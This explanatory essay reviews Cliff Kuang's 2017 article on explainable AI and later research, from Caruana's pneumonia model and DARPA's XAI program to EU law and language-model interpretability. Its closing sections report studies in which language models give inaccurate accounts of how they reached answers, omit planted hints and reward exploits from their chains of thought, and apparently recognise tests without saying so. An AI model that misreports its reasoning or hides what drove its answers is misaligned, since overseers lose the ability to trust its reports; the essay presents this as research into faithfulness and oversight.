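# Cliff Kuang's 2017 article "Can A.I. Be Taught to Explain Itself?" and what explainability research found afterwards

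## What the article reported and what it led readers to expect

Cliff Kuang's feature *Can A.I. Be Taught to Explain Itself?* appeared in The New York Times Magazine on 21 November 2017. It is about explainable artificial intelligence, the attempt to build AI systems that give people understandable reasons for their outputs. By then, programs that learn from examples had become very good at tasks such as recognizing pictures, but the researchers who built them often could not say how the programs did it. According to Penguin's author page, Kuang is a user-experience designer and journalist, and a former design editor at Wired and Fast Company.

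The article opens with Michal Kosinski, a psychologist whose program guessed from dating-profile photographs whether people were gay or straight, and who could not work out what it based its guesses on. Kuang then turns to Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who in the 1990s advised a hospital against using his own program. Next is David Gunning, who runs a $75 million program on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Trevor Darrell, who leads one of the teams Gunning funds, wants to have a second AI system describe the first. After a passage on a European data-protection law, Kuang turns to Chris Olah at Google, who makes pictures of what the parts of a system respond to. The article ends with Kuang imagining Kosinski using Olah's tool.

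### Neural networks and faithful explanations

Most of the systems in the article are neural networks. A neural network is a calculation made of many small steps of the same kind, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and every later layer works on the activations of the layer before it. In a network that names dog breeds, the last layer has one neuron per breed, and the network's answer is the breed whose neuron has the highest activation. A deep neural network is one with many layers.

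Training usually starts from random weights. A program shows the network labeled examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, often repeating this millions of times. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, compared the network to a box with millions of knobs, as Scientific American reported. Engineers write the training procedure and choose the number of layers, but they don't set the weights by hand, and the rule that labels a photograph "golden retriever" exists only in the weights' final values. Anyone with the file can read every weight but won't find a reason for the label there, because a single weight rarely stands for anything a person would recognize, such as ears or fur.

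What counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. A person whose loan application has failed wants a reason she can act on or dispute, while an engineer looking for faults wants to know the mechanism. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton distinguishes how a model works from what other information users can get from it. Research on giving users reasons they can understand is called explainable AI, or XAI; interpretability is research on what a trained model has learned and how it computes its outputs. Lipton points out that people often give each other reasons without revealing any mechanism, and that the way a person makes a decision may be quite different from the way they explain it.

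That gap is harmless unless the reason given is false. An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. Suppose a bank's network rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but a separate program, built to give reasons that customers find sensible, blames her income. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If she gets a raise and applies again, the network will still reject her because of her postcode. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, propose a criterion that would have exposed the error: people can interpret a model to the degree that they can predict how a change in an input will change the output.

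Explanations added after training are especially prone to this failure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as approximations of the model, and they may not match how the model reached its decision. A transparent model, one simple enough that a person can read its whole rule, avoids the problem because the rule is the explanation.

### Caruana's pneumonia model

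Caruana's work is the article's example of a transparent model. It began with an opaque model, a neural network he trained as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the project's datasets, which recorded 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 10.86 percent of whom died.

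The network was the most accurate method in the study. On another of the project's datasets, it scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact a single weight, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5. When someone at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center asked whether to start using the network, Caruana said no.

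The reason was a rule about asthma learned by another program in the study, one that produced readable if-then rules. The rule assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where good treatment lowered their death rate below that of the general population. But a program that used the pattern to decide who gets a bed would send asthmatics home, without the treatment that had kept them alive.

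Caruana's team was sure that the neural network had learned the same thing, and could have fixed it, for instance by retraining without the asthma variable. But Caruana told Kuang he worried about the mistakes nobody had spotted, asking "what else did the neural net learn that was equally wrong?" Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive care and so looked safe to send home. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma error, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

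The transparent model in Kuang's article is Caruana's later attempt to get a neural network's accuracy in a form that people can check. It is a sum:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age. Each fⱼ is a curve that assigns risk points to every value of that fact. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer, and can be shown as a colored grid. The constant β₀ sets the baseline. The function g converts a probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the points can be added. Software learns the curves from the data as combinations of many small decision trees. It then looks for pairs that account for some of the remaining error and keeps the best, which for pneumonia meant 10 out of 1,035. The finished model consists of 56 charts and the constant.

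The model then adds up the points to make a prediction. The baseline death rate of roughly 10 percent corresponds to about −2.2 points. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk for a patient with no other points from 10 percent to about 14. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which alone raises the risk from 10 percent to at least 23. The model seems to have lost little accuracy. It scored 0.857 on the 14,199 patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on that dataset, so Kuang's statement that the new model matches the network is close to right.

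A doctor can see that the asthma chart dips below zero, and can delete or redraw it. The charts also made chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appear to protect patients, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was the reason there too. The 1990s study had missed both. These findings partly answer the question of what else the network might have got wrong, and I think they show the method's value better than the asthma story, which everybody already knew.

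The age chart is harder to interpret. Predicted risk climbs steeply from the late sixties, levels off around 90, and then drops for patients over 100. In Kuang's article, Caruana attributes the drop to doctors, who seem to try harder for a patient who has reached 100 than for one of 93. Round numbers do affect medical practice. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* points out that two standard intensive-care scores set a threshold for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, at 3.5 mg/dL. The 2015 paper, however, had described the drop as probably an artifact of the fit, because very few patients were over 95 and the error bars were wide.

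In his lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) again attributed almost all jumps at round numbers to human, social or policy effects. He recommended repairing the age curve before anyone uses the model for treatment decisions, though a health insurer could use the original. The chart shows what the model does with a patient aged 101 but not why the data look that way, so even a faithful explanation of a model can mislead someone who takes it for an explanation of the disease.

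Kuang also reports that the technique does not work on images, so Kosinski could not have used it on faces. Part of the reason, according to Weld and Bansal, is that images, sound and text can have millions of inputs, and transparent models then perform much worse than deep networks. The charts would also be useless because the brightness of one pixel, unlike a person's age, means nothing on its own. A dog's ear, for example, can appear anywhere in the frame. Even a small picture of 200 by 200 pixels would need 40,000 curves, with some 800 million possible pairs to choose from.

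The current version of Caruana's model trailed the leading opaque methods in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, the rows and columns that the method was made for. By October 2026 it won 45 percent of its comparisons with other methods on that benchmark, while the best opaque model won 95 percent, according to the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). It did better on a collection of small datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), by Jia, Singh and colleagues, including Caruana, ranked it ahead of the popular opaque method XGBoost but behind TabPFN, a large pretrained network.

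### Five expectations

Most of the expectations in Kuang's feature are people's hopes. The article gives no probabilities, and the only date it attaches to any expectation is May 2018, when the European law takes effect. Five of the expectations are definite enough to compare with what happened later.

1. Doctors will not trust an AI system that cannot explain itself, and European law will require explanations. Kuang states the part about doctors flatly, in his own voice. He is just as flat about the law at first, but later adds that some legal scholars think it may be toothless, and that compliance might come down to fine print and an extra check box.
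2. Fitting AI to human psychology will make it both more useful and more powerful. Kuang presents this as Gunning's hope for the 12 research projects that DARPA is funding.
3. A second network can describe what the first one is doing. Darrell sounds sure of it ("The solution to explainable A.I. is more A.I."). Kuang is more careful: trained on captioned baseball videos, the pair "should" be able to find every double play by the Boston Red Sox, and "could potentially" show which cues gave the team away.
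4. Researchers can label the concepts inside a network and then use them for reasoning. Gunning calls the labels "the real secret". The reasoning is conditional on them: if the labels work, the concepts could serve as the hand-written rules did in expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that drew conclusions by combining such rules.
5. A tool like Olah's could have shown what Kosinski's classifier saw in the faces. This one is Kuang's own. He writes that Kosinski "might have been able" to find out with Olah's tool or a similar one, then drops the caution and predicts an answer as obvious as a picture.

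Kuang raises the main doubt himself. He calls Darrell's proposal the "Hamlet strategy", because it gives a network something like an internal monologue, and immediately asks whether the network's concepts match the words people use for them. A network might identify the Red Sox by their logo, or by some obscure signal, such as "median facial-hair distribution", that happens to correlate with the team. A second network trained to write from human captions could well produce "the logo" as the explanation in both cases, and a reader could not tell from the sentence alone which signal the first network had used. Caruana's charts avoid this problem only because their variables, such as age and asthma, had names before training began.

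## Explanations for users: DARPA's program, doctors and European law

DARPA's program ran many experiments to test whether explanations help the people who read them. Kuang writes that the program grew out of a complaint. In 2014 Gunning went to a brainstorming session in North Carolina, where researchers pitched intelligence analysts new ways of finding and displaying patterns in data. One analyst rejected them all. She had no use for a picture of another recommendation. If she was going to sign off on a decision, she said, "I need to be able to justify it."

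In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning recalls an analyst with much the same problem. Her name went on the recommendation, so she would take the blame if the algorithm was wrong. More accurate software would make fewer mistakes, but she would still have to justify decisions she couldn't explain.

### How the program worked

DARPA published its call for proposals on 10 August 2016. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) is about end users, meaning people who depend on a system's output but did not build it. Its examples are an analyst who needs to know why an algorithm flagged some activity, and an operator who has to decide when to use an autonomous vehicle. Gunning left it to others to make tools for developers.

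Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems that explain themselves, and a twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the eleven teams, said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million.

In its call, DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain, and it suggested three ways around this. A team could build transparent models, as Caruana had, and try to make them more accurate. It could modify a deep network so that it learned features people recognize, or train a second network to write the explanations, as Darrell's team at Berkeley did. Or it could leave the opaque model alone and fit a simpler one to its behavior, which DARPA called model induction. For a bank's loan network, a program would feed in thousands of made-up applications, record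 the answers, and look for a short formula that gives nearly the same answers. This works on any model, but like other explanations added after training, the formula may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

At a meeting for bidders the next day, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed five measures of a good explanation:

- **Satisfaction:** Does the user find the explanation clear and useful?
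- **Mental model:** Does the user know the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can she predict what it will do?
- **Task performance:** Does the user make better decisions with the explanation?
- **Appropriate trust:** Does the user rely on the system when she should, and only then?
- **Correctability:** Can the user find and correct the system's errors? Gunning marked this one as extra credit.

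A plausible but unfaithful explanation can satisfy users and still give them a poor mental model of the system, so ratings alone were not enough. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the teams' planned experiments, in which people would do a task with the explanations switched off, partly on or fully on, and also with a conventional system that offered none.

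### Choosing examples

Kuang mentions a team at Rutgers whose system justifies a decision by finding a telling example in its training data. The team calls the method Bayesian teaching. It treats the explainer as a teacher who picks examples for a pupil, and it uses a second image classifier to simulate the pupil. The rule for choosing is:

P(τ | y\*, d\*) ∝ f(y\* | d\*, τ)

Here d\* is the picture, y\* is the label the network gave it, and τ is a possible set of training pictures to show. The function f gives the probability that the simulated pupil, having learned from τ, would give the picture the same label as the network. The higher that probability, the more likely the method is to show the set. If the network has labeled a picture of a barn "flagpole", the method looks for two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead the pupil to choose "flagpole" too. Applied to pixels,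 the same rule produces a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input said to have mattered most.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested this on 631 people. Each participant saw pictures with two possible labels and predicted which label the network had chosen. The researchers selected the pictures so that the network was wrong on two out of three. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Participants without any explanation were right 49.8 percent of the time, and those given well-chosen examples and saliency maps were right 55.0 percent of the time.

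The small gain was the net result of two larger changes in opposite directions. Participants with explanations caught 44.0 percent of the network's errors, compared with 32.5 percent for those without, but they recognized only 78.9 percent of its correct answers, compared with 85.3 percent. Without help, people mostly assumed that the network saw what they saw, and the explanations made them more suspicious. Suspicion helps when most of the answers are wrong, but if the network had been right nine times out of ten and these rates had stayed the same, participants with explanations would have judged about 75 percent of its answers correctly, compared with 80 percent for those without.

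Saliency maps helped people catch errors, while well-chosen examples helped them recognize correct answers. Across all the conditions, simply showing examples made no significant difference.

### Testing saliency maps

Researchers also used saliency maps to explain agents, programs that learn to play video games by trial and reward. One way to make such a map is to blur a small region of the screen and record how much this changes the agent's preferences among its possible moves. Repeating this across the screen shows which regions the agent is sensitive to, but the viewer still has to infer what the agent is trying to do.

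David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which was part of the Charles River team, told Kuang that people should be able to make informed decisions about trusting autonomous systems. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims in 11 papers that other researchers had based on these saliency maps. Only three came with any further experimental evidence. Some would have been hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

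They then tested three such claims themselves, using editable versions of two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known trick is to open a tunnel and send the ball behind the wall. The saliency map lit up at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. If so, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, its brightness varied with the tunnel's position.

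The maps did no better in Amidar, a maze game. The displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent might be using the score to find its way. When the researchers changed the score display, the agent played worse, and some changes hurt its play much more than others, but the maps looked nearly the same each time. Enemies close to the player had also seemed brighter than distant ones, but measurement showed almost no relationship between distance and brightness. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them with experiments. In Kuang's baseball example, a bright patch on a Red Sox logo would be a reason to edit the logo out of the video and see whether the network still recognizes the team.

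### What users learned from different explanations

At Oregon State University, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with another kind of explanation. Their 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, watched an agent control a tank that had to attack one of four areas at each turn. The agent scored each possible attack by adding up the rewards it expected:

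Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here, s is the situation in the game, a is an action, and each c is one type of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly city. The researchers showed the terms of this sum as bars. The agent uses these same numbers to choose its actions, so the explanation can hardly misrepresent how it chooses.

One group saw the bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. After 14 decisions, participants described in writing how the agent worked. Only the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the group that saw neither. The bars revealed a flaw in the agent, which expected heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. But how well participants predicted the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to another,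 and no group showed signs of improving with practice.

The team later gave people a routine for studying explanations. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues borrowed this routine from the US Army's after-action reviews. Before each decision under review, participants said what they thought should happen. Afterwards they described what had happened and why. In a test with a different game, people who followed the routine reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for people who had the same explanations but no routine. They also found more of the agent's known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. I find this the most encouraging result of the three projects.

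### What the program concluded

When the program ended in 2021, its managers and lead evaluator published an account of it. About 12,700 people had taken part in its studies, about 1,900 of them guided by a researcher. The authors were judging their own work, which is a reason to discount their praise, but in several of their conclusions they admit that a plan had not worked out.

DARPA originally planned for the teams to spend the last two and a half years testing their systems on common problems. It dropped this plan, reasoning that it would learn more from a wide range of tasks, and the evaluator instead scored the design of each team's user studies. That may have been sensible, but without a direct comparison of the three strategies, DARPA could not show which worked best.

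DARPA also wanted the psychology team to build a computational model to predict how effective an explanation would be. This proved "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. This was the biggest setback to Gunning's hope of fitting AI to human psychology, since a developer who wants to know whether an explanation helps still has to try it on people.

There was somewhat more support for his other hope, that explainable systems would also be more powerful. The authors reported evidence that training a system to produce explanations can improve its performance at the task itself, because it can also learn from the explanations. This runs against the trade-off the program started from, though they cautioned that it may not hold in every case. They found no universal solution. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and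 software that could adjust in this way was still far off.

The authors also remarked that the "AI apocalypse" had faded from an imminent danger to "a distant curiosity". If this was a forecast of the debate, it was a poor one. Within two years the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

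### Do doctors need an explanation?

Kuang wrote that doctors "won't trust an A.I. unless it can explain itself". His article also gives a counterexample, a hospital employee who asked about using Caruana's opaque network.

A randomized study gives better evidence. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

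Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a normal model and its explanations than they were unaided. With a biased model that gave no explanations, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that adding explanations did not prevent a drop in accuracy. The size of the fall suggests that clinicians were following the biased model's advice even when it came without reasons.

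The explanations should have revealed that the models were biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that they highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these explanations were still misled. This was a survey, with no real patient at risk, and clinicians may be more careful on a ward, though they are also busier there.

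Explanations can help when the AI is good. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists worked both with a plain AI system and with one that explained its predictions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless cases they cleared, was 79.9 percent with the plain system and 82.7 percent with explanations. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

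Kuang was right that explanations make AI more welcome. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites studies in which clinicians accepted AI more readily when its results made clinical sense to them. In work on pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs), explanations that highlighted a patient's individual risk factors helped clinicians interpret the output and discuss it with patients. These findings suggest that clinicians prefer AI with explanations, which is weaker than the refusal to use unexplained AI that Kuang described. A doctor who likes an explanation may also still follow bad advice, so acceptance doesn't establish appropriate trust, which was DARPA's fourth measure.

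### Does European law require one?

Kuang wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would require any decision made by a machine to be "readily explainable", and later cautioned that many people found the law vague. The International Association of Privacy Professionals repeated the claim to its members in *Limited transparency behind AI decisions proves to be concern for researchers* but left out the caution.

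The text is narrower than his first version. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It generally forbids them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty by itself. If a doctor consults an AI system and then makes up her own mind, her decision would normally fall outside Article 22.

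Kuang quotes researchers at Oxford who thought the GDPR could force companies to overhaul their algorithms. Three others at Oxford, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, had already argued in 2017 that the law contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They read it as requiring companies to describe in general terms how a system worked. They pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out.

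The EU Court of Justice took a broader view on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Article 15 entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

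There is now a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, so Kuang's first version looks better than it did in 2017. But the explanation need not reveal any mechanism. Telling people how a change in their data would have changed the outcome is close to the criterion Weld and Bansal proposed. A bank can work this out by running an opaque network again with a different income or postcode.

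The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A person who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

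Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the kinds that Article 86 covers. The proposal left the date for Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and without those rules it is hard to say whose decisions the article covers.

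## A second network that describes the first

Darrell's idea of having a second network describe the first grew out of work on captions. Around 2012, according to Kuang, he and some colleagues connected a network that recognized objects in pictures to one built for translating languages, and fed the pair thousands of captioned pictures. The language network learned which words went with which activity in the image network, and together they could describe new pictures. Soon afterwards, an audience member at one of his talks complained that his methods would never be explainable. Darrell answered that they could be made explainable in the same way, with one network doing the task and a second describing the first.

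There was also a practical reason for using two networks. Darrell and his collaborator Kate Saenko thought that requiring a network to explain itself would probably make it slower and less efficient, as Boston University's *Humans and computers learn to trust each other* reported in 2017.

### Explaining bird photographs

By the time of Kuang's article, the Berkeley group had already built a system like this for birds. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) starts from a classifier that names 200 North American species and is right 84 percent of the time. For each photograph, a language network receives the classifier's answer and 8,192 activations from the layer just before the answer, then writes a sentence one word at a time.

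The example sentences came from a collection of 11,788 photographs with five sentences each. The people who wrote them were describing the bird, not explaining why it belonged to its species. A network that only imitated them might write "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", which fits a western grebe but also a Laysan albatross. So the training objective, which the program tries to make as small as possible, has two parts. Leaving out the averaging over examples, it is:

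L = −log p(w | I, C) − λ E[p(C | w̃)]

Here w is a sentence written by a person about photograph I, which shows species C. The first part is small when the language network gives that sentence a high probability. The second part concerns w̃, a sentence written by the language network. A separate classifier predicts the species from w̃ alone, and p(C | w̃) is the probability it gives to the correct one. The constant λ sets the weight of the second part. The language network is rewarded for sentences that identify the species, which encourages it to mention details such as the grebe's red eye.

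The reading classifier could name the species from 59 percent of the resulting explanations and 22 percent of plain descriptions, though training had rewarded explanations that let it do so. Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, compared with 2.92 for a version that received only the species name, without the photograph, and 3.11 for plain descriptions.

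Much of what makes an explanation sound right can apparently come from the label alone. When the researchers gave the finished system a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it described colors that weren't in the picture. Their follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a critic that checks whether each phrase matches the photograph. The critic can flag a mention of a red belly the bird doesn't have, but it can't detect whether a red eye the bird does have played any part in the classifier's answer.

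Hendricks and colleagues called their sentences justifications, which show the user how the visible evidence fits the answer. They distinguished these from introspective explanations of how the classifier reached the answer, such as "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation", which is of little use to a bird watcher.

The training objective explains why a describer could cite the Red Sox logo even when the first network had relied on facial hair. A sentence like "because of the logo on their caps" scores well on both parts of the objective, since it resembles what human captioners would write and lets any reader name the team. The formula doesn't measure how the first network arrived at C. Even if that network's activations contained no information about a logo, the describer could supply one from the label, as it did with the painted bunting's colors.

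Saenko said in Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible* that researchers need to know that the network "is not just giving us what we want to hear".

### Explanations for a self-driving car

Darrell's group then tried to tie the sentences to the first network's workings. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, trained a controller that takes dashboard video and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. It divides each image into 240 regions and gives each one an attention weight, with the weights adding up to one. A region with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the prediction. A second network writes sentences in two halves, such as "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway". It learned from the comments of people who had watched 77 hours of driving and described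 it as if they were driving instructors.

The researchers compared three ways of connecting the text network to the controller. Three judges rated the explanations for 250 stretches of video, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two approved it.

| Version | Attention weights used by the text network | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment | The controller's own | 62.4% |
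| Weak alignment | Its own, with a penalty for departing from the controller's | 66.0% |
| Rationalization | Its own, with no penalty | 64.0% |

The penalty is λ Σ αᶜ(log αᶜ − log αʲ), where αᶜ is the controller's weight for a region and αʲ is the text network's. It is zero when the two sets of weights match.

Weak alignment beat rationalization by five clips out of 250, and the version tied most closely to the controller came last. The judges rated how well each sentence fitted the driving, and an explanation made up afterwards can fit just as well. In one clip, the controller gave high weight to the car ahead. The aligned versions generated the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalizing version produced the explanation that the car was turning right. Ratings alone would rarely reveal this kind of difference.

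Alignment doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Kim and colleagues point out that a region can have a high attention weight without affecting the controller. Their training sentences also came from onlookers, because nobody can supply the controller's real reasons as training data.

### Language models that explain themselves

By 2025 a single network could do the task and write the explanation. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). When asked how it solved a problem, it will write a fluent answer, but the answer may not match the computation it used.

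In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with simpler components that people can label, and traced which of them influenced the answer. They found two parallel paths. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a final digit of 5. Together, these results gave the model's answer, 95, which is the number near 92 that ends in 5.

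When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The trace showed no sign of carrying, though tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method the model described is the one people learn at school, and the one they explain in the texts the model learned from. The model learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them, by getting better at predicting the answers.

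Explanations are easiest to get wrong when they are written after the answer. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, and they may need those written steps to solve a hard problem. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this text includes what influenced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. For example, they told the model that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, or that the model had gained unauthorized access to the solution. They then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one.

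Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The rates were lower, at 20 and 29 percent, for the hints a developer would most want to know about, such as the stolen solution. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason. The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to do so on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time.

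### Rebuilding an activation from its description

The closest later counterpart to Darrell's idea is the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations instead of its answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the solution is to train another model to reconstruct the activation from the description.

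Both models start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer at one token, a long list of numbers, in the place where a word would normally go. It then writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers of the same length. Training adjusts both models to bring the rebuilt list ĥ as close as possible to the original h. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

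FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The bird system similarly had a classifier recover the species from the sentence alone. But this text has to contain enough information to reconstruct the network's internal state, not just its answer. A network that recognizes the Red Sox by their logo would have different activations from one that relies on beards, so a stock sentence about caps could not be used to reconstruct both.

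At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers taught it to imitate another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would pick up from a text. Imitation brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions sometimes capture things that affect what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, before the model started the next, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's real activations. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

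One could object that pushing a model towards the word "mouse" will naturally make it write "mouse". Another test is less open to this objection. A prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and changed nothing else, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the setup was fragile, and small changes to the prompt altered the model's choices.

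The method has also been useful in practice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They also applied the method to 16 standard tests of the model. On ten of them, the descriptions suggested in more than 5 percent of transcripts that the model had recognized a test. On seven of those ten, the model's own text contained no mention of this.

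Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about the theme of a text were right, but only 28 percent of its claims about named people or things and 24 percent of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several tokens. They could check only claims about the text the model was reading. No similar check exists for claims about the model's beliefs or plans, which are the ones people most want to read.

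They raise a deeper objection themselves. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might draw its own inferences from an activation and describe something the original model never worked out. For instance, if it detects signs of a police report, it could add a suspect because police reports usually have one.

An outside experiment shows that the reconstruction score does little to prevent this. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes verbalizers trained for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began training on deliberately false guesses, such as a claim that Latin American textiles came from Portuguese fishing villages. After full training, 99.3 percent of its claims were wrong, yet it scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a verbalizer trained normally. Even the normal verbalizer's share of correct claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent as it learned to rebuild activations.

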